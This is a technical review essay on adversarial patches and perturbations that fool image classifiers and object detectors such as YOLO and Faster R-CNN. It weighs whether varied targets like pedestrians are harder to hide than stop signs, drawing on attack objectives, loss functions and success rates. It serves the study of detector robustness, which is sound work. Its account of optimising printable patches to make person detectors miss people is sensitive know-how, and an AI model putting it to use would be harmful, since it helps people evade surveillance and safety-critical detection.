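Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet images, about ten for each of its 1,000 classes, and changed each pixel by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. The perturbations changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. The rates on the original 10,000 images were almost the same. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from 500 images still changed the label of more than 30% of the new images, although at least half of the classes had no example among the 500.

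"Universal adversarial perturbations" uses the geometry of the classifier to explain why a single change can fool it on most images. For each image, the researchers computed the smallest change that alters its label, and found that these changes pointed in similar directions for very different images. On the network CaffeNet, a random change of a given size fooled about 10% of images. A random change of that size within the 100 most common directions fooled 38%, and the optimised perturbation fooled 85%. The classifier therefore has some of the same weaknesses on pictures of unrelated things, and an attacker can exploit these without knowing what a picture shows.

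This is strong evidence that one pattern can work on very different images. But the perturbation covers the whole image, so an attacker can't simply place it in a scene. Any change of label also counts as a success in these results, even a change from one wrong label to another.

### The toaster patch

Brown and colleagues, a team at Google, applied the same idea to a patch that anyone could print. They wanted a classifier to report a label of their choice, such as "toaster", whenever the patch was in view:

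$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\, t \sim T,\, l \sim L}\Big[\log P\big(\hat y \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\Big].$$

The operation $A$ rotates and rescales the patch $p$ according to $t$ and pastes it onto image $x$ at position $l$. The objective is the average log-probability of the target label $\hat y$ over random images, positions, sizes and rotations. This is EOT with an added average over images. The patch can land anywhere in the image, so the method doesn't use the object's shape.

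Brown and colleagues computed patches on a single ImageNet classifier, on five together, and on four with the fifth held back for testing. As a control they used a picture of a real toaster, which worked much less well. They pasted patches of each size at random positions onto 400 randomly chosen test images. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a survey, gives success rates that appear to come from this experiment. When the patch covered 10% of the image, the rate was about 89% for the single-model patch and 95% for the five-model patch. On a square image, a square patch of that size is about a third as wide as the picture. Brown and colleagues note that an attack on one known image can need a much smaller area, sometimes a single pixel of a 32 × 32 picture.

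In the best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook on it as a banana, with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker added to the table, VGG16 labelled the scene a toaster, with 99% confidence.

There is little other evidence for the printed patch. Brown and colleagues published this example and a video but no success rate for it, and they did not account for the printer's colours. They also tried the patch on a phone application whose model they had not used, and it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

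Even so, the digital results contradict Thys and colleagues' claim in its broad form. ImageNet's photographs differ from one another far more than pedestrians do, and Brown and colleagues had computed a single patch for all of them more than a year earlier.

### Outweighing an object and hiding it

The toaster patch worked without making the banana look any less like a banana. A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each label and usually converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

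$$P(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The probabilities add up to one, so one label's probability can rise only if others fall. Suppose there are only two labels, and "banana" scores 8 and "toaster" 4. The classifier then reports a banana with 98% confidence. If a patch raises the toaster's score to 13, the classifier reports a toaster with 99% confidence, although the banana's score is still 8. The patch only has to raise the toaster's score above the score of whatever else is in the picture, so it matters little whether that is a ripe banana, a green one or a dog.

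Brown and colleagues attribute this to how engineers train classifiers. A photograph may contain several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to pick out the most conspicuous item.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, found supporting evidence in a classifier's scores. They gave VGG19 a photograph, a universal perturbation with the target label "sea lion", and the sum of the two. The scores for the sum closely followed those for the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those for the photograph. They describe the photograph as acting like noise on top of the perturbation. When they computed a perturbation for one particular photograph instead, the photograph's own features remained dominant. They tested faint changes to whole images, so the finding applies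 to patches only by analogy. The effect was also weaker for universal perturbations without a target label.

A detector can report both the toaster and the banana, so Brown and colleagues expected it to label their patch a toaster and still find everything else. *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) shows examples of this, in which Faster R-CNN still recognised all the objects around the toaster patch.

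YOLOv2, for instance, calculates each box's objectness as $\sigma(t_o)$, without dividing a fixed total among the boxes. If a banana's box has $t_o = 2$, its objectness is 0.88, and it stays 0.88 even if a second box, around the patch, has an objectness of 0.99. To hide the banana at a detection threshold of 0.4, the attacker has to lower the banana box's $t_o$ to below about −0.4, while the banana's pixels still provide the evidence that raised it to 2. The object's appearance could matter in this case, because different objects may provide different evidence.

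A patch that does not touch the object can lower this score only if the score also depends on the surroundings. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, using YOLOv2 and the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. They computed one patch for each class and pasted it into the top left corner of images in which it did not overlap any object of that class. The patches lowered the mAP from 76.85 to 56.24. They then altered the network so that its later layers could not combine information from neighbouring positions. The patches no longer had any effect (the mAP was 59.55 without them and 59.57 with them), but the detector became much less accurate on ordinary images because it had lost context that helps it find objects.

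Some detectors do have a form of competition between objects. Faster R-CNN passes on only its best-scoring proposals, so a patch that generated enough high-scoring ones could in principle crowd out the rest. In a detection transformer, each part of the computation divides a fixed amount of weight, called "attention", among all regions of the image. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) designed patches that draw most of this weight. A patch covering 0.5% of the image reduced the mAP of DETR, an early detection transformer, to less than 3% on COCO. They optimized each patch for a single image and a fixed position, so the result does not show that the same patch would work in other scenes.

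### DPatch

Liu and colleagues at Duke University attacked Faster R-CNN and the first version of YOLO on PASCAL VOC in 2018, almost a year before Thys and colleagues published their work on people. During optimisation, Liu's group replaced each image's correct annotations with a single box around the patch, then adjusted the patch until the detector's output matched this false annotation as closely as possible. They aimed to make the detector treat the patch as the only object in the scene.

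By default the patch was a 40 × 40 pixel square in the top left corner, though some versions were only 20 × 20. Unlike the untargeted version, the targeted version gave the patch a class label, such as "tv".

| Detector | No patch | Untargeted patch | Targeted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 75.10 | 2.90 | 0.98 |
| YOLO | 65.70 | 3.4 | 1.85 |

Liu and colleagues report a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.00 for the untargeted patch on YOLO, but their results for the 20 classes average 3.4. For the class "person", the untargeted patch reduced Faster R-CNN's average precision from 78.60 to 1.69.

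Because false detections also lower average precision, Saha and colleagues excluded those at the patch from their own results. But false detections cannot fully explain DPatch's results, in which the "tv" patch reduced the score for horses from 84.50 to 0.16. Falsely detecting televisions doesn't lower the score for horses, so the detector must have missed or mislabelled the horses.

The choice of label made a large difference. After the same number of optimisation steps, patches with the labels "cow" and "tv" reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to below 1, while "bike" and "boat" reduced it to 24.72 and 33.50. Position mattered little, at least when the optimisation had included random positions. A "bike" patch gave an mAP of 25.51 in random places and 25.14 in a fixed corner.

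Liu and colleagues ran all of these tests digitally and, more seriously, never restricted the patch to valid pixel values, as Lee and Kolter (2019) discovered in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*. If 0 is black and 1 is the brightest value a pixel can have, Liu's optimiser could choose 5 or −3, which a program can feed into a network but no printer or screen can produce. DPatch attacked detectors with varied targets, including people, before Thys and colleagues did, but its published results do not show that an image with valid pixel values could have the same effect.

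### Lee and Kolter's patch

Lee and Kolter, at Carnegie Mellon University, published their own patch two months after Thys and colleagues. They kept the correct annotations and maximised the detector's error on them:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D,\, t \sim T}\Big[J\big(f_\theta(A(p, x, t)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $y$ lists the true boxes and labels in image $x$, and $J$ is the detector's training loss. After each step, the program clips every pixel to the range from 0 to 1.

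Lee and Kolter suspect that DPatch rewarded the wrong behaviour. Once a detector has found the patch, DPatch's loss penalises it only slightly for also reporting other objects, and in their tests the detector often reported both. DPatch's objective mainly tried to make the patch outweigh everything else, but a detector doesn't have to choose one object. Lee and Kolter's loss rises most when the detector misses every real object.

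They tested both methods on YOLOv3 with COCO's 80 classes. In the unclipped test, the patch was 120 × 120 pixels and stayed in the top left corner of a 416 × 416 image. In the clipped test, it was 80 to 120 pixels wide and appeared at random positions, with small rotations and changes in brightness. The table gives the mAP.

| Detection threshold | No patch | DPatch, unclipped | Lee and Kolter, unclipped | DPatch, clipped | Lee and Kolter, clipped |
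|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 9.21 | 0.25 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 7.23 | 0.1 | 34.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 4.88 | 0.05 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

When its colours were clipped to valid values, DPatch was only slightly better than a random image. Lee and Kolter's patch was much stronger, though it also lost some of its effect. The clipped patches also had to work in random positions and sizes, so the table cannot show how much of that loss came from clipping.

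Lee and Kolter summarise their result as a drop from 55.4 to single digits, but those two scores come from different thresholds. At the threshold where the detector scored 55.4 without the patch, it scored 13.8 with it. The single-digit score came at a threshold of 0.5, where the detector scored 40.9 without the patch.

Some of the drop may also come from false detections or from patches that happened to cover an object. The patch contains zebra stripes, and at the lowest threshold "zebra" had the lowest average precision of all the classes, possibly because the detector reported zebras that were not there.

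Lee and Kolter printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam connected to YOLOv3. In their examples, the detector stopped detecting objects that the patch did not touch, even moving ones, as long as the patch stayed still. The patch worked less well on objects farther from it and failed on those that YOLOv3 had detected with high confidence. They give no success rates, so the evidence for the printed patch consists of selected pictures and a video.

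### What many classes imply about variety

Lee and Kolter's digital result counts against any strong version of the variety argument. If differences in appearance were the main obstacle, a patch for 80 classes should be harder to make than a patch for people alone, because it would have to work despite the differences between a giraffe and a bus as well as those among people.

A weaker version of the claim that varied targets are harder still holds, because a patch that works in any scene may avoid the problem of variety without solving it. A detector uses many of the same internal features for every class, and the patch may disrupt these almost regardless of the object's appearance. We can therefore learn little from such a patch about how much variety would hinder an attack that has to cancel the evidence from a particular coat or pose.

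Saha and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between object classes, because each patch had to hide only one class and all the patches measured 100 × 100 pixels and occupied the same corner of the image.

| Class | Average precision without the patch | With the patch | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 79.25 | 29.66 | 49.6 |
| Bird | 77.19 | 39.70 | 37.5 |
| Cat | 80.59 | 44.41 | 36.2 |
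| Person | 75.41 | 65.20 | 10.2 |
| Bottle | 49.70 | 44.67 | 5.0 |
| Dining table | 77.39 | 77.12 | 0.3 |

People were among the harder classes to hide, as the variety argument predicts. But the patches also worked well on birds and cats, which vary a lot, and had little effect on bottles, which are fairly uniform. Differences in how much the detector relies on context could explain these results just as well as variety does. The aeroplane patch may have benefited from the plain sky around many aeroplanes. Lee and Kolter's results for people are also inconclusive. At a threshold of 0.5, "person" kept the highest average precision of any class, 23.06, but they do not give its value without the patch.

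Position is a separate difficulty. In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) attacked YOLOv3 on COCO and counted how many detections disappeared compared with a plain white patch in the same place, to exclude objects that the patch merely covered. A patch optimised for the centre of the image removed 95% of detections there, but only about 18% after they moved it by as little as one pixel. When they varied the position during optimisation, the patch removed 73.5% of detections at random positions. A patch can therefore generalise well to new images and objects but mostly fail in a new position, so success at a fixed position does not show whether it could work in front of a moving camera.

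Size also limits these attacks outside the laboratory. In tests by Pavlitskaya and colleagues, patches narrower than 60 pixels in a 416-pixel image never removed more than half of the detections, though they tested size on only eight images. Lee and Kolter's smallest clipped patch was 80 pixels wide, or 19% of the image's width. A print 40 centimetres wide would fill that much of the width only within about 1.8 metres of a camera with a 60-degree field of view.

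Pavlitskaya and colleagues first optimised their patches only for changes of position, and the printed patches made no objects vanish. After adding random changes of colour, size and rotation, they report an average success rate of 56.1%. They present this as a real-world result but describe runs on 10,000 stored COCO images, so it is unclear how much of it they measured with a camera.

Lee and Kolter tested only YOLOv3, with full access to the model. More recent work suggests that other detectors are also vulnerable. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) computed patches using only the detectors' outputs. It reports that the patches strongly suppressed detections on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and substantially suppressed them on YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) trained YOLOv10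 to resist patches, then computed new ones against the retrained detector, which recovered only part of its normal accuracy.

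## Why variety within a class should make an attack harder

A patch leaves most of its wearer visible, so it has to outweigh the evidence from that person's particular coat, build and pose. Thys and colleagues argue that this makes people much harder targets than stop signs.

Later papers often repeat this claim without testing it. Pavlitskaya and colleagues write that high intra-class variance made the attack on people "especially challenging", and *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* draws the same contrast with stop signs. Thys and colleagues themselves make the argument in a short list of differences.

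### The four differences

The list has four items:

- "The appearance of people varies much more." Thys and colleagues mention clothes, skin colour, size and pose, whereas stop signs always have the same octagonal shape and are usually red.
- People appear in "many different contexts", but stop signs mostly stand at the side of a street.
- A person looks different when "facing away or towards the camera".
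- There is "no consistent spot" on a person for the patch, while its exact position on a stop sign is easy to calculate.

Only part of this difficulty comes from variety within the class. Difficulties that would remain if the patch had to hide just one person in one outfit have other causes.

| Difference | What changes | Remains for one person in one outfit? |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes, skin colour, build | The member of the class | No |
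| Pose | The shape of one member | Yes |
| Context | The scene | Yes |
| Facing towards or away | The view | Yes |
| Place for the patch | The patch's position on the body, which depends on build and pose | Partly |

It is better to treat changes in pose separately, as deformation, because they are neither differences between members of a class nor viewing variation in the usual sense. A person who sits down looks very different, even though it is the same person and the camera hasn't moved. A stop sign is rigid, so its shape doesn't change in this way unless it is bent.

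A predictable context can make an attack harder in one way and easier in another. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) observed in *Seeing isn't Believing* that detectors are sensitive to an object's usual background. A detector is more likely to recognise an altered stop sign if the scene is outdoors and there is a pole under the sign. This extra evidence makes the attack harder, but the attacker also knows which backgrounds to prepare for. Zhao and colleagues prepared for them using pictures of roads from a search engine. With people, an attacker has to prepare for more kinds of scene, but each scene probably helps the detector less.

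When a person turns away from the camera, the problem is more basic than a change of appearance, because a patch on the chest is hidden and no pattern can work unseen. A detector still needs to recognize a person from behind, whereas it has no need to recognize the blank back of a stop sign.

Movement also contributes to the placement problem. Thys and colleagues put the patch at a fixed position relative to the detector's box around each person. If someone stretches out an arm and the box becomes 60 centimetres wider on that side, its centre moves 30 centimetres, although the chest has not moved. Pavlitskaya and colleagues found in tests that such shifts matter most for a patch optimised at a single position.

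Placement also limited how much variety Thys and colleagues could include. They used the Inria dataset, which consists mostly of full-body pictures of pedestrians, and rejected COCO and PASCAL VOC because people appear there in too many forms. Even a lone hand may be labeled "person" in those datasets. Their experiment therefore covers people in different clothes but leaves out much of the variety that a general-purpose detector has to handle.

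### One object or a whole class

The survey *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes three kinds of attack by the range of inputs they must work on. A data-specific attack is for one input, such as one stop sign. A class-universal attack should work on every member of a class, and a data-agnostic attack should work on any input.

The survey classes both the stop sign attacks by Eykholt et al. and Chen et al. and the patch for people as class-universal. For the stop signs, this is mostly an assumption, because the researchers tested very few real signs and the label is justified only if other signs are nearly identical. By the same definitions, the stickers for the microwave and the coffee mug were data-specific.

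Variety within a class matters only if the patch has to work on the whole class. Someone who wants to hide only themselves has one body and knows what they will wear, so their patch has to withstand changes of view, scene and pose but doesn't have to work on anyone else. Sharif and colleagues carried out this kind of attack with eyeglass frames printed for individual wearers. Similarly, a patch could be computed from footage of the place where it will be used. Thys and colleagues expect this to work better than using a general dataset, but they did not test it.

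A patch that worked on a whole class would let someone share one design with many people. Brown and colleagues warned that an attacker could distribute a finished patch over the internet for others to print. The claim that people are harder targets combines two comparisons, one between people and stop signs and one between a whole class and a single object. A fair test would compare one person with one sign, or all people with all signs.

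### The argument in two formulas

A printed patch cannot change, so one meant to hide a whole class must work on members that were not in the attacker's photographs. The same pattern may work better on some members of a varied class than on others, so a patch of limited strength should hide fewer of them.

Let $R(p; o)$ be the average detection score of object $o$ when it carries patch $p$. The average covers many views $v$, and to keep the formula short, $v$ also includes the scene:

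$$R(p; o) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim V}\Big[S\big(f_\theta(I(o, v, p))\big)\Big].$$

An attacker with a single target needs to average only over views and solves

$$\min_p\; R(p; o).$$

An attacker who wants to hide any member of class $C$ has to average over members as well:

$$\min_p\; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim C}\big[R(p; o)\big].$$

ShapeShifter uses the first type of objective, pasting one drawing of a stop sign onto many backgrounds in many positions. Thys and colleagues used the second type, replacing the single drawing with photographs of different people.

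For any class,

$$\min_p\; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim C}\big[R(p; o)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim C}\Big[\min_p R(p; o)\Big].$$

The left side is the lowest average score the attacker can get with one shared patch, and the right side is the average when every member has its own best patch. Lower scores are better for the attacker. The inequality holds because a member's own best patch works at least as well on that member as any shared patch. The difference between the two sides is how much worse the attacker does by using one shared patch. It is zero if the same patch is best for every member, and the formula does not imply that it is large.

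The attacker has another problem, because nobody can photograph every person. In practice the program minimises the average over $n$ sampled members,

$$\hat R(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(p; o_i),$$

and the resulting patch $\hat p$ usually works less well on new people. This loss is the generalisation gap:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim C}\big[R(\hat p; o)\big] - \hat R(\hat p).$$

Computer-generated views can narrow the generalisation gap for changes of angle or light, but a thousand versions of the same pedestrian still show only one member of the class. Suppose 5% of people wear long dark coats. A random sample of 20 people has about a 36% chance of including nobody in such a coat ($0.95^{20}$), compared with 0.6% for a sample of 100. Photographs of more people can close the gap, but a single patch must still work on all of them, which limits how well it can work on each.

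### A toy case

The following numbers are invented, and real detectors are much less simple. Suppose that the detector gives every member of a class a score of 0.9 without a patch and reports a member only if its score is at least 0.4. The patch is a vector $p$ with two components, which could represent the strengths of two visual features. Its length can be at most 1, because a real patch has limited size and contrast. Each member has a response vector $r$, and the patch lowers its score to

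$$0.9 - r \cdot p.$$

In a uniform class, every member has the response $(0.6, 0)$. The attacker puts all the strength into the first component by choosing $p = (1, 0)$. Every score falls to $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$, and the detector misses the entire class.

In a varied class, half the members respond as $(0.6, 0)$ and half as $(0, 0.6)$. Each member is as vulnerable as before, since the right patch would still lower its score to 0.3, but the attacker has to divide the patch's strength between two directions. The even compromise, $p = (0.71, 0.71)$, has length 1 and lowers every score to about 0.48, so the detector still reports everyone. Hiding the whole class would require both components to be at least $0.5/0.6 = 0.83$, and therefore a length of about 1.18, compared with 0.83 for the uniform class.

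An attacker who minimises the average score would choose this compromise, although it hides nobody. The patch $(1, 0)$ gives scores of 0.3 and 0.9, so its average is worse (0.60 instead of 0.48), but it hides half the class. If the attacker's photographs showed only members of the first group, optimisation would produce $(1, 0)$. The patch would then appear to succeed completely but would fail on every member of the second group.

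More groups make the compromise weaker. If $k$ equally large groups each respond to a different component, a patch split evenly among the components lowers each score by only $0.6/\sqrt{k}$. With four groups, the scores fall to 0.6, and hiding everyone would require a patch of length 1.67.

This result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.5 instead of 0.4, the even compromise with two groups would hide everyone. The result also assumes that every member starts at 0.9. In a varied class, some members are unusual or partly covered, and the detector may give them lower starting scores. With the threshold at 0.4, the even compromise hides anyone who starts below about 0.82. Variety can make some members easier to hide, even if it makes hiding all of them harder.

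### Different appearances and similar responses

The toy case depends on differences in how the detector responds to a patch, but Thys and colleagues describe differences in how people look. A patch can have the same effect on the detector for two people who look very different.

Suppose the patch has three components and the two groups respond as $(0.55, 0.24, 0)$ and $(0.55, 0, 0.24)$. The groups still differ, and both vectors have a length of about 0.6, as before. But the patch $(1, 0, 0)$ uses only the component that affects both groups and lowers every score to 0.35, so the detector misses everyone. With two groups, a patch of length 1 can hide the whole class unless the angle between their responses exceeds about 67 degrees.

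There is good reason to expect such common features, because a detector has to label both someone in a black coat and someone in shorts as "person", so at some stage it must convert very different pixels into similar outputs. A patch that disrupts the features both share may work almost regardless of their clothes. Faces also differ from person to person but have the same general layout, and *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) reports patches that suppressed correct detections across many faces. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues are further evidence, as is Lee and Kolter's patch for 80 classes.

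However, a detector may produce similar outputs for different people while relying on different features. It might recognise one person mainly by the head and shoulders and another by the legs. A chest patch that disrupts the first set of features may leave the second intact. A detector trained on a varied class may need to use several features, because no single one is always visible. Variety would then make the attack harder by giving the detector spare evidence, a different mechanism from the compromise in the toy case.

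Researchers could measure this directly. For each member of a class, backpropagation gives the change to the patch that would lower the score fastest, which is the real counterpart of the response vector. If these changes had closely matching directions for stop signs but not for people, that would strongly support the variety argument. Thys and colleagues report no such measurement.

### Stop signs vary too

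The unusual stop signs that Chen and colleagues found in COCO are all octagonal and mostly red, so a detector can still rely on common features. But Chen and colleagues started from a clean drawing of a sign and did not try the attack on the unusual ones.

Signs also differ in size. According to Hingun and colleagues, American stop signs may be 24, 36 or 48 inches wide, depending on the road. A square patch 10 inches wide covers about 21% of the smallest sign but only 5% of the largest, so a patch that works on a small sign may fail on a large one.

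The early posters covered the whole stop sign, so they hid most differences between signs, such as old graffiti and faded paint. A patch on someone's chest leaves the face, hair, sleeves and legs visible. This difference in coverage could therefore explain some of the difficulty that Thys and colleagues attribute to variety within the class.

A patch for a nearly uniform class can still miss more than half of its members. *The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2020) describes a partly transparent pattern placed on the camera's lens to hide every stop sign in view. The pattern prevented the detection of 42.27% of them. It also had to leave the detection of other classes intact, and the detector still found nearly 80% of those objects. That extra condition and the faintness of the pattern may explain the low success rate on stop signs.

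Hingun and colleagues' benchmark also offers a rough comparison between narrow and broad classes. The simpler version groups signs by shape and size, so its class "circle" can contain many different designs. If variety makes an attack harder, one patch should do worse on these broad classes, and Hingun and colleagues thought the simpler version intuitively favoured the defender. But the smallest patch was more effective against Faster R-CNN in the simpler version than in the full one. This is weak evidence against the variety argument, because the two versions use differently trained detectors, which could explain the difference.

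### Size, shape and familiarity

People and stop signs differ in several other ways that could make people harder to hide.

The attacks also differ in how much of the target the patch covers. ShapeShifter altered everything on the stop sign except the white letters, and Zhao and colleagues' stickers covered 20% to 25% of the sign. Thys and colleagues tested a patch about 40 centimetres square on people. If a standing person's box is 1.75 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide, that patch fills roughly 15% of it. *DAP* (2023), an attack on person detectors, varied the patch's size relative to the person's box and found that larger patches generally worked better. A larger patch can also make up for variety among targets. In the toy case, the patch hides everyone once its length reaches 1.18.

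The target's shape may also make an attack harder. A flat sign's appearance changes in simple ways when the camera moves, but a body curves away from the camera and bends. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) treats large objects that are not flat as a separate problem and attaches screens to them. Even a single curved car can be hard to hide, regardless of how much cars vary. Screens can change patterns, so they don't fit the assumption that a patch is a fixed pattern.

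Detectors may also be trained on more examples of people than of other objects. In the PASCAL VOC images that Saha and colleagues used, people appear in 2,097 images, cars in 775 and sheep in 98. If the training images have similar proportions, the detector has been trained on far more examples of people, including some who are partly hidden or badly lit. It might then give people higher scores before a patch is added, or use more kinds of evidence to detect them.

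Saha and colleagues' results only slightly support this explanation. Across their 20 classes, the rank correlation between the number of images and the average precision lost to a patch is about −0.2, so common classes were only slightly harder to attack. The attacker also had more images for optimising patches against common classes, with 643 for people compared with 36 for sheep, which should have helped the attack on people.

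### Comparisons between classes

A better test would attack several classes with the same method. Zhao and colleagues applied their hiding attack to a stop sign, a car and a monitor, but published success rates only for the stop sign.

*TPatch* (2024) provides the clearest comparison, testing eight classes on three detectors with a patch that covered about 20% of the object. The patch is meant to be harmless until an attacker uses ultrasound to blur the camera's picture in a particular way. Overall, the hiding attack succeeded in 79.4% of tests on Faster R-CNN, 94.0% on YOLOv3 and 91.9% on YOLOv5. People were the hardest class to hide from each detector.

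This supports Thys and colleagues' claim that people are harder. Relative size is unlikely to be the reason, because the patch covered about the same share of the object in every class, but this does not show that variety is the reason. People are also more deformable, the detector was trained on more examples of them, and their tall, narrow shape leaves the head and feet far from a patch on the torso. The definition of success also complicates the comparison, because an attack counted only if the detector missed the object with the blur and detected it without the blur. A patch that hid people even without the blur would therefore have counted as a failure.

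Attack success can also differ widely between classes for reasons unrelated to the variety of the target. Another experiment in the same paper tested whether a patch could make a classifier report a chosen label. On Inception v3, it succeeded more than 99% of the time for "traffic light" and 0.04% of the time for "trolleybus", because a small pattern can imitate some classes more easily than others. The labels with the lowest success rates were largely the same across classifiers. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) also found that success depended on the target class, with a similar pattern across detectors of different designs. This suggests that the cause lies more in the classes or the training images than in the design of any one model.

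Saha and colleagues computed one patch for each class and also a separate patch for every photograph. Comparing the two gives a rough estimate of how much weaker an attack becomes when photographs share a patch. The table shows how many points of average precision YOLOv2 lost.

| Class | Separate patch for each photograph | One patch for the class |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 34.2 | 49.6 |
| Cat | 23.7 | 36.2 |
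| Car | 17.6 | 19.2 |
| Person | 15.8 | 10.2 |
| Bottle | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 20.6 | 20.6 |

People were harder to hide than average even when each photograph had its own patch. Such a patch doesn't need to work on the people in any other photograph, so variety between photographs cannot be the reason. Switching to a shared patch made the attack 5.6 points less effective for people and 5.7 points less effective for bottles. If variety made the attack harder, the drop should have been larger for people, because bottles are much more uniform.

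But the comparison is seriously flawed, and sharing a patch could reduce its effectiveness by much more than the table shows. In theory, separate patches should do at least as well as a shared one, yet they did much worse on aeroplanes and cats. This is probably because each separate patch was optimised for at most 250 steps, while the shared aeroplane patch was optimised for about 68,000. The test images also differed somewhat between the two experiments.

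These patches also sat in the corner of the image, so they worked by changing the object's surroundings. Saha and colleagues retrained the detector on pictures of objects pasted into unrelated scenes, to make it rely less on context. The retrained detector was just as accurate on aeroplanes without a patch, but a new patch lowered its score for aeroplanes by only 9.1 points, compared with 49.6 before. For people, the loss fell from 10.2 points to 1.8. Much of the difference between these classes therefore came from context, and the classes might rank differently in their vulnerability to a patch on the object itself.

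Other comparisons disagree on which class is hardest. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes, Saha and colleagues' patches reduced the average precision for cars from 59.0 to 31.8 and for people from 51.7 to 34.2, so people were again harder to hide. But *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes a universal patch that worked best on people and worst on cars.

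To isolate the effect of variety, an experimenter would have to change it without changing the class. They could compute one patch on people in identical uniforms and another on the same number of people in varied clothes, keeping the poses, patch size and detector the same. If variety is the main obstacle, the first patch should hide new people in that uniform much more often than the second hides new people in other clothes. None of these studies made that comparison.

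## The first printed patch against person detectors

Thys and colleagues took photographs of many pedestrians and optimised a single pattern to lower the detector's scores on all of them, without trying to describe how one pedestrian differs from another. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* credits them with the first physical attack on person detection, and later researchers still use their patch as a baseline.

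### From one sign to many pedestrians

The program first ran YOLOv2 over the photographs to draw a box around each person it found. It then pasted the current patch at the same place in every box, ran the altered photographs through YOLOv2 again and measured how strongly the detector still responded to the people. The optimiser adjusted the patch to weaken that response, and the cycle repeated.

The photographs showed people with different clothes and builds against different backgrounds, and the boxes determined where the patch went. The detector drew the boxes, so nobody had to mark people by hand, and an attacker could use any collection of images or video. As in expectation over transformation (EOT), the program also changed each pasted patch at random to imitate the camera's effects.

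The optimiser minimised a loss with three parts:

$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}.$$

The first two parts are the penalties on unprintable colours and on abrupt changes between pixels. The third, $L_{obj}$, is the detector's highest score in the image, and most of the paper's experiments concern which score to use.

In some ways this procedure is easier for the attacker than the real task. The program pasted a patch onto everyone the detector found, including people with their backs to the camera, whose bodies would hide a real patch. The patch also stayed in the same place in the box throughout the optimisation, so nothing in the optimisation favoured a pattern that still works off-centre.

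The photographs also helped. Thys and colleagues chose Inria's images of full-body pedestrians to suit surveillance cameras. These pedestrians gave the patch a consistent place and varied more in clothing and build than in pose or framing.

### Which score to lower

YOLOv2 multiplies a box's objectness score by its "person" score and compares the product with a threshold. An attacker can therefore lower either score or the product, and Thys and colleagues tried all three.

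Lowering the "person" score raises the score of at least one other class, because the class scores in a YOLOv2 box add up to one. Suppose a box has an objectness of 0.8, and a patch cuts its "person" score from 0.9 to 0.1 but raises "teddy bear" to 0.8. Multiplying objectness by class score gives 0.08 for "person" and 0.64 for "teddy bear", so the detector reports a teddy bear where the person stands.

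In the experiments, one patch optimised to lower the product of the two scores came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Thys and colleagues point out that such a patch transfers less well to detectors whose training data contain no teddy bears.

Lowering objectness avoids this problem because it lowers the product for every class at once.

A patch that lowers objectness may strengthen the evidence for a person. Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, examined patches made by this method with Grad-CAM, a technique that estimates how much each part of an image contributes to a chosen output. The patch's pixels often contributed more to the "person" score than the rest of the picture. Changing a pixel in the direction that lowered objectness raised this contribution for 50.3% of the patch's pixels, but for only 7.93% of ordinary ones. Liang and colleagues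 suggest that the patch resembles a person inside a person and confuses the detector, but they say they cannot prove this.

Thys and colleagues then pasted the finished patches into Inria's test photographs, with the same random changes as before, and measured recall:

| Patch | Recall | Share of people missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Random noise | 87.14% | 12.86% |
| Lowers the class score | 77.58% | 22.42% |
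| Lowers the product | 39.31% | 60.69% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.46% | 73.54% |

The noise patch is an important control because any square on the torso hides part of the body. The detector missed 12.86% of people with the noise patch and 73.5% with the objectness patch, so the objectness patch's pattern accounts for about 61 percentage points. The class-score patch raised the miss rate only about 10 points above that of noise.

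Lowering objectness worked better than lowering the product, which is surprising because the detector compares the product with its threshold. Thys and colleagues don't explain this. They report one recall figure for each objective, and every optimisation starts from random pixels, so some of the 13-point difference could be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the class-score patch's result, because that patch was much weaker.

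### The 100% baseline and the threshold

The detector finds 100% of people without a patch because Thys and colleagues used its own boxes on the unaltered photographs as the correct answers. Running it on the same photographs again had to give a perfect score.

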